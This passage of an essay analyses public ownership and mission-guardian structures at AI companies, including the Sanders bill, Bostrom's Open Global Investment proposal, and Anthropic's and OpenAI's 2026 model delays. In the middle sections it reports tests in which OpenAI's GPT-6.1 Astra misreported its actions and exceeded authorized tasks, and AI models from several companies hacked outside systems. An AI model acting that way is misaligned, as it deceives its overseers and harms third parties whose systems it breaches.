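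The bill would also weaken the existing mission guardians. It gives the government half of every class of shares and overrides any company charter that says otherwise. Read literally, it would require OpenAI to issue the government as much Class N stock as the OpenAI Foundation holds, and Anthropic to issue a second Class T share. The commission would then have as many votes in choosing directors as the Foundation has at OpenAI and the trust has at Anthropic. Two bodies with public purposes might block each other, which could leave the existing directors and managers in charge.

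Another clause forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies. This partly answers the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. But it might also prevent the most useful thing a common owner could do. For example, the clause would probably stop the commission from using its votes to make OpenAI and Anthropic both delay dangerous models by six months, so that neither lost customers to the other.

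A government can also have a lot of control over AI companies without owning any shares, as events in 2026 showed. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and export controls kept two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for most of June. Anyone who wants public ownership mainly for safety has to explain what shareholder votes would add to these powers. One possible answer is that directors see problems earlier than regulators do.

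### The state as owner and regulator

DeHaven mainly objects that a government with shares in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally. The government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them", and it can sue or subsidize them. If it owned half of OpenAI at the November valuation, a safety order that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the public fund $31 billion. Officials might hesitate to issue that order, especially if the loss reduced payments to voters just before an election. They might also go easier on OpenAI than on a competitor in which the government had no stake.

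The US government's stake in Intel is the best-known American precedent. In August 2025 Trump called for the chipmaker's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later the government announced it was taking about 10% of the company, which Trump said he had suggested to Tan. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the government paid $8.9 billion, including $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had already won but not received. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reported that by October 2026 the stake had been worth as much as $61 billion and then dropped to roughly $41 billion within weeks.

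Intel was an excellent investment, but it is weak evidence for a public wealth fund. The gain is about $95 per American, and no scheme exists to pay it out. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington's portfolio had "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". The deal also supports DeHaven's argument, because Intel was not negotiating freely after the president had demanded its chief executive's resignation.

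A stake in Nvidia, which Trump said in November he would have "loved" to take, would create a more direct conflict of interest. The government decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, and as a shareholder it would profit from approving those sales. It already has a similar incentive, since Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses.

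David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries more about what a government might do with AI than about how well it would invest. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports his warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that a government-controlled AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He blamed Altman and Dario Amodei for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment, and said he could "almost support" the Sanders plan as a tax on their stupidity.

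Sacks's warning is a serious objection to voting shares and board seats, but a much weaker one to a fund with no votes. The Sanders bill contains some protection. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, the president could remove them only for misconduct or poor performance, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. But the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, who often belong to the president's party, would supply the lists of candidates, and four commissioners would be a majority. A government could also misuse AI as a customer or regulator, so refusing shares would not remove the danger.

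Defenders of public funds reply that good design can separate the owner from the regulator. Winston Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, makes this case with examples from South Korea and Singapore, and proposes reinvesting much of the money instead of paying it all out. In Canada, according to the Hoover Institution, an independent board chooses the public pension fund's managers and investments, and politicians can change the rules only with broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Norway has similar protections, but its parliament still argues about which companies its fund should exclude. The Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies it partly owns because the fund invests abroad, an advantage that an American fund for American AI companies would not have.

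These protections also work against Sanders's second aim, because the more firmly a law keeps politicians away from the fund's votes, the less control the fund gives voters over AI. That loss matters little for a fund designed only to share gains, so the defenders' reply works much better for Altman's plan than for Sanders's.

Some critics think the companies would gain most from public ownership. Prospect suggests a fund may be a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". News of Altman's offer came six days after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, which gives this suspicion some support. But a company could offer shares both to please a government and because its leaders believe in the idea. CEPR argues from the left that public money flowing into AI shares would inflate a bubble and let billionaires sell at high prices. That objection applies to a fund that buys shares, but neither Altman's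 gift nor Sanders's levy would put public money into the market.

The forum post *Is Bernie’s AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad* is more hopeful, arguing that a public fund might make companies give more weight to AI risks, as the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to. This would work only if the fund had votes and used them for safety. If the fund made popular annual payments, it would be under pressure to protect them by voting against safety measures.

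### Open Global Investment

All of these plans leave out the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, suggests a different kind of public ownership in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments everywhere would be able to buy their shares.

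In Bostrom's fullest example, a single listed company leads the work from the United States. Foreign governments may invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and charities that serve all of humanity ideally hold a large block. The company's board meets more often than usual and has its own resources for oversight. The American government can still forbid an unsafe product or halt development, but it promises not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Placing data centers in several countries would make those promises harder to break. Another version has several competing companies, much like today, and Bostrom does not choose between the two.

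The three alternatives to this model are each named after a historical project. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the atomic bomb. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund and run together. Intelsat began in 1964 as an American-led satellite network owned by many countries, and those that used it more held larger stakes. It later became a private company.

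| Model for AGI | Who owns it | Who decides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | That government | Rivals have strong reasons to race or sabotage it |
| CERN | Member states | Their representatives | Slow to set up, and hard to keep secure |
| Intelsat | Member states, in unequal shares | Mostly the largest owners | Needs a treaty that the leading country will accept |
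| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, within the host country's laws | Poor people own little, and the host may break its promises |

Bostrom's strongest argument is that the model could start immediately. Stock markets and property law already exist, while an international organization might take years to negotiate, and no such organization has ever run a leading AI project. Foreign investors already fund American developers: SoftBank and a group from the United Arab Emirates took part in OpenAI's November funding round. Bostrom also hopes that rivals who own part of a project will feel less need to race against it. He accepts that China would not give up its own efforts, though it might pursue them less urgently.

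He also claims that the model would be fairer than nationalization, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If 4.2% of the world's people shared a project equally and everybody else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, which is slightly more equal. The calculation is right, but it makes the model look fairer than it is. A poor American would own something under nationalization and probably nothing under open investment, while a poor Nigerian would own nothing under either. Most of the improvement would go to fairly rich people outside the United States. Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor, but 1% of OpenAI cost $12.5 billion in November, more than many poor countries' governments spend in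 a year.

Owning shares may also bring little influence. In Bostrom's example, three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and founders could hold the 1,000-vote class. A founder with 0.1% of the shares would then have about half the votes if everybody else held one-vote shares. The figures are only illustrative, and Bostrom also wants votes to be widely spread. But Anthropic has since listed its shares and attracted public investors while keeping almost all control from them, so the market will not spread votes by itself.

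Open investment would also spread shares among more people than any structure yet tried, which would make the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe more likely. Bostrom expects AGI to affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they will care about more than profit. If everyone on Earth owned an equal part of Tern, its owners would bear all the harm from an accident and would vote to test the model. But in practice wealthier people own more shares, and the people most exposed to an accident might own none.

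Bostrom also suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. Under Delaware law they could sue only as shareholders, and the safe harbor for directors would make the case very hard to win.

The host government's promises are probably the weakest part of the proposal. A foreign investor has to believe that the United States will regulate a company strictly enough to prevent a catastrophe but never use the same powers to take the company's value. If an AI model goes offline for a month, the investor may not be able to tell which of the two is happening. Congress can also repeal its own promises, and most Americans in the June survey supported the Sanders levy, which would halve every foreign investor's stake. Treaties would make the promises firmer, but they would take time to negotiate, and the proposal would lose some of its main advantage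 over CERN and Intelsat. Bostrom says he does not hold the proposal with great conviction and mainly wants people to compare it with the alternatives.

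## Do these structures change what AI companies do?

Public ownership of AI companies is still a proposal, but the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already have power over two leading developers. If that power matters, it should affect what the companies do. In 2026 both companies held back models, and Anthropic also dropped one of its oldest safety commitments.

### What would count as evidence

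Good evidence that a company's structure affects what it does would be a decision that cost the company money, that outsiders could trace to the structure, and that a conventional company would not have made. Suppose Tern, the hypothetical developer, tests its model for six months at a cost of $35 million. If Tern's founder wanted the tests anyway, the trust that elects its directors made no difference. The same is true if Tern's biggest customers had refused to buy an untested model, because any company would then have waited.

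Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described a clearer test case in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Trustees might want a couple of months of extra testing on a very advanced model, while the founders and employees want to release it. Tallarita thinks the founders and employees could then neutralize the trust together. NPR reports that dissolving the trust takes all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, whereas press reports before the listing gave an 85% threshold.

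As far as outsiders can tell, no dispute like this happened at either company in 2026. Managers announced and defended all the decisions discussed below, so any influence the mission guardians had is hard to separate from what the managers wanted.

### Two models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor. It let a limited set of partners use the model to defend their software. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Nolan (2026) reported that the company made a model of the same class generally available on June 9.

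*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* found elements of a publicity stunt in the announcement, because a company whose model beats its top competitors loses little by waiting and gains attention. This suspicion was reasonable in April, but it weakens with every month that competitors have to catch up. Four months of limited sales probably did cost the company money. Even so, a conventional company might also have hesitated to sell a tool that could help criminals break into critical software, if only to protect its reputation.

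The trust's role in withholding Mythos is doubtful. Anthropic began withholding it in February, before directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board in mid-April. The trustees may still have encouraged the decision, since Anthropic says they also advise the board and the company's leaders on reducing AI's risks. But if the leaders already agreed with that advice, they would probably have done the same without it.

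In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes tests in which the model misreported its actions and went beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

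OpenAI's safety staff gave the public explanation. Under the company's framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the decision, and it is unclear whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee asked for it. Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, which is only weak evidence that it did.

OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, where customers would not want an assistant that misreports its own work. Its models had already broken into Hugging Face and accessed an Australian health database that summer, so another incident would have been very expensive. OpenAI also still had a new model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

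Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the committee influences such decisions. If OpenAI would shelve a model like this 60% of the time with an influential committee and 50% without one, the news should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to only about 55%. For the same reason, most of the restraint AI companies showed in 2026 is weak evidence about their structures.

### A promise dropped and a training run delayed

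In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced the commitment with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

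The promise had become far more expensive to keep. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion in the month it dropped the promise. A pause that cut the company's value by 5% would have cost investors $200 million in 2023 and $19 billion in 2026. Tech Trenches does not claim that the valuation caused the change, and Kaplan's argument might have persuaded people who owned no shares.

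The trust, which still lacked a majority on the board, did not prevent this. Perhaps the trustees agreed with Kaplan that one company's pause does little good while others continue. The promise had looked like Anthropic's firmest safeguard, but it lasted less than two and a half years, with the trust in place the whole time.

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic may wait longer if the improvements fall short. It has moved dozens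 of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training.

Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That makes the delay look more voluntary than OpenAI's decision about Astra. But protecting model weights from theft also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a conventional company might have done some of the same security work.

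Outsiders cannot check the dates, because Anthropic never published its original schedule. Tech Trenches points out that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and that a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Ordinary securities law therefore gives the public a better reason to believe the delay was real than anything the trust has done. Investors did not seem worried, as the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

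The six-week delay probably affects safety less than its length suggests. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and nothing obliges its competitors to wait, so dangerous AI capabilities may arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

Single decisions can also mislead readers about a company's overall direction. The research group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei published his first call for a slowdown while METR was still assessing the company. The measurement is rough, but an acceleration of that size suggests that Anthropic's structure probably does not restrain it very much.

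In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defended Anthropic's record, writing that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His examples, which thezvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include strict filtering of biological information, the Mythos delay, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices required sacrifices but thinks that outside pressures forced several of them. The critic Nathan Calvin lists $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research and the dropped pause commitment. A chief executive with Amodei's beliefs could have made all the choices on both lists at a company without a trust.

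### Developers without mission guardians

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no mission guardian. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* describes how Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta pioneered shares that let founders keep control with a minority of the equity. SpaceX followed, giving Musk and other insiders ten votes per share. These founders can ignore investors who want more caution as well as those who want quick profits. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion over the issue, The Straits Times reports.

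Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who both saw OpenAI's 2023 crisis from inside, also chose not to copy its structure when they founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, respectively. Neither company is among the three that Fried and Reiter identify as having guardians who can override investors, so apparently neither founder wanted guardians. They may have concluded that guardians do not work, or may simply have preferred to keep control themselves, as founders usually do.

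Having a published safety framework does little to distinguish companies with guardians from those without. Anthropic released its scaling policy first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released similar ones by mid-2024, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Californian and European law has since made such documents largely compulsory. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi has appreciated the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google's, but thinks xAI or Meta could probably game any reporting rule easily. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its more serious policy separate.

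Companies with and without guardians also don't differ clearly in whether they disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models broke into outside systems during tests. Meta and Google, which have no guardians, have made similar admissions, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). A company that reports more incidents might be more careless, or it might be looking for them more thoroughly.

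Companies with guardians have a modest lead on outside review. Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Evaluators have received less than that, thezvi writes, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the companies also still decide who gets in. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the company's pace of development, so other researchers cannot check the central finding. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

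Even a large difference between the two groups would not show that structure caused it. Google earns most of its money from other products, so it can delay a model more easily than OpenAI can. Governments also push all the developers towards caution, whether or not they have guardians. For example, the US government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and companies of both kinds signed the White House accord.

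Leaders' beliefs are the hardest factor to separate from structure. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, and Amodei chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME judged that Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which would be at least as much as anything the company gave up in 2026. The trust did not exist until 2023, and although Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, that status allowed the delay without requiring it.

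This suggests that cautious founders choose these structures, and that their companies would be cautious without the structures for as long as the founders kept their beliefs. The trust would then be useful mainly if the founders left or changed their minds, a situation nobody can observe yet.

### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled large companies for decades, so their record might seem to show whether such control changes what a company does. Fried and Reiter examine two of these companies, the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and also describe the German engineering company Bosch.

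| Company | Who has the votes | Who receives the profits | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust, with about 80% | The trust, to run a school, and other shareholders | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | The foundation, for medical research and other causes, and other shareholders | Yes |
| Bosch | An industrial trust, with 93%, and the founder's descendants | Mostly a charitable foundation, which owns about 94% | No |

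Hershey's legal structure closely resembles OpenAI's. In both, a charity whose board chooses its own successors appoints every director of a Delaware company that also has outside investors. But the Hershey trustees' duty is to keep the school funded. If Hershey gave up $100 million of profit for some public cause, the school would lose its share, and trustees who allowed this would be failing in their duty. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's directors might have to give up that much profit to fulfill their duty.

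One of the four stated aims of Novo Nordisk's foundation is to provide a stable basis for the company's business. It does this mostly by keeping control of the company, which deters takeover bids and activist investors. The other three aims are to fund medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and scientific and humanitarian causes, all of which need a steady income from the company. Bosch has no outside investors who could object when its guardians put other goals ahead of profit.

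These companies show that a foundation can keep control of a large, successful business for a long time. They provide much less evidence about whether it would stop a profitable product for the public's sake, because their missions rarely call for that. Guardians can also have their own interests. Fried and Reiter cite a 2008 study by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, which found that the trust's control of Hershey imposed costs on the company's other investors even without a conflicting mission. A closer comparison for AI would be a foundation that made its company withdraw a profitable drug that regulators still allowed.

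### Does restraint hand the market to competitors?

A company that turns down profitable opportunities may lose investors and researchers to one that accepts them. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good, because others will rush to take what those companies give up. Engineers can also take an abandoned project to another company or start their own company.

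The fear that these structures would make it hard to raise capital has not come true for the two leading examples. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. Its listing raised another $81.3 billion and a private share sale alongside it $26 billion, bringing its total for the year to about $202 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and $11 billion in November. Few companies have ever raised so much, and Anthropic did so after warning investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit notes.

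The sums invested show that a guardian with formal power does not deter investors, but nobody knows how they would react to one that regularly stopped profitable products. Investors may have paid so much because they expect the guardians not to use their power. An investor who sees a 1% chance that the trustees will one day halve the company's value should pay only 0.5% less for the shares. OpenAI's investors also insisted on changes first, including the end of the profit caps.

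Amodei argues that restraint helps Anthropic recruit. He writes that many of the thousands of people it has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that when candidates tell other companies this, those companies take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His account is believable, though he is the one doing the recruiting. thezvi adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. The practices that attract people are also mostly things the managers do, so the effect does not depend on who elects the board.

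The most serious part of the objection is the loss of ground to competitors. If Tern is two months ahead and delays its model by six, a competitor can release an equally dangerous one after two. The last four months of delay still cost Tern money but no longer protect anyone from that danger. Waiting does the most good when Tern has a long lead or its competitors wait too. Kaplan gave nearly the same argument for dropping the pause commitment, so competition has already weakened one safeguard at a company with a guardian.

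Competitors do sometimes follow, however. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman agreed publicly and said that OpenAI had been discussing the same thing for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of waiting and reduce the need for guardians at individual companies, although someone inside each company would still have to notice dangers the law does not cover.

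### Trust that the companies may not have earned

Before ringing the opening bell at Anthropic's listing, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start. If customers, researchers and lawmakers believe this because of the trust and the public benefit charter, they might check the company less than they would an ordinary one. The structure could then do harm even if it doesn't restrain the company. Whitehead warns that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper.

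Some critics think Anthropic has not earned this trust. thezvi argues that the company is racing to build superintelligence so it can lead a race to the top on safety, and calls its idea of the top "woefully inadequate". If that is right, drawing competitors into both races may do more harm than good.

The charge that Anthropic is racing has some support, since METR found that its development had sped up and Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. This does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, but a company can be more careful than all of its competitors and still not be safe. The comparison may matter most to someone deciding where to work, but a lawmaker needs to know whether any of the companies is careful enough.

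Anthropic has made some effort to be judged on results by publishing a Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), which it plans to do every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires. The report ends with commentary from the trust. But the company chose the standards and assessed its own progress, and trustees are unlikely to say in the company's own publication that they lost an argument.

Misplaced trust would do the most damage if it led to weaker laws. In October, critics attacked a leaked Anthropic draft bill. Calvin said it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. In November, Amodei wrote that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.
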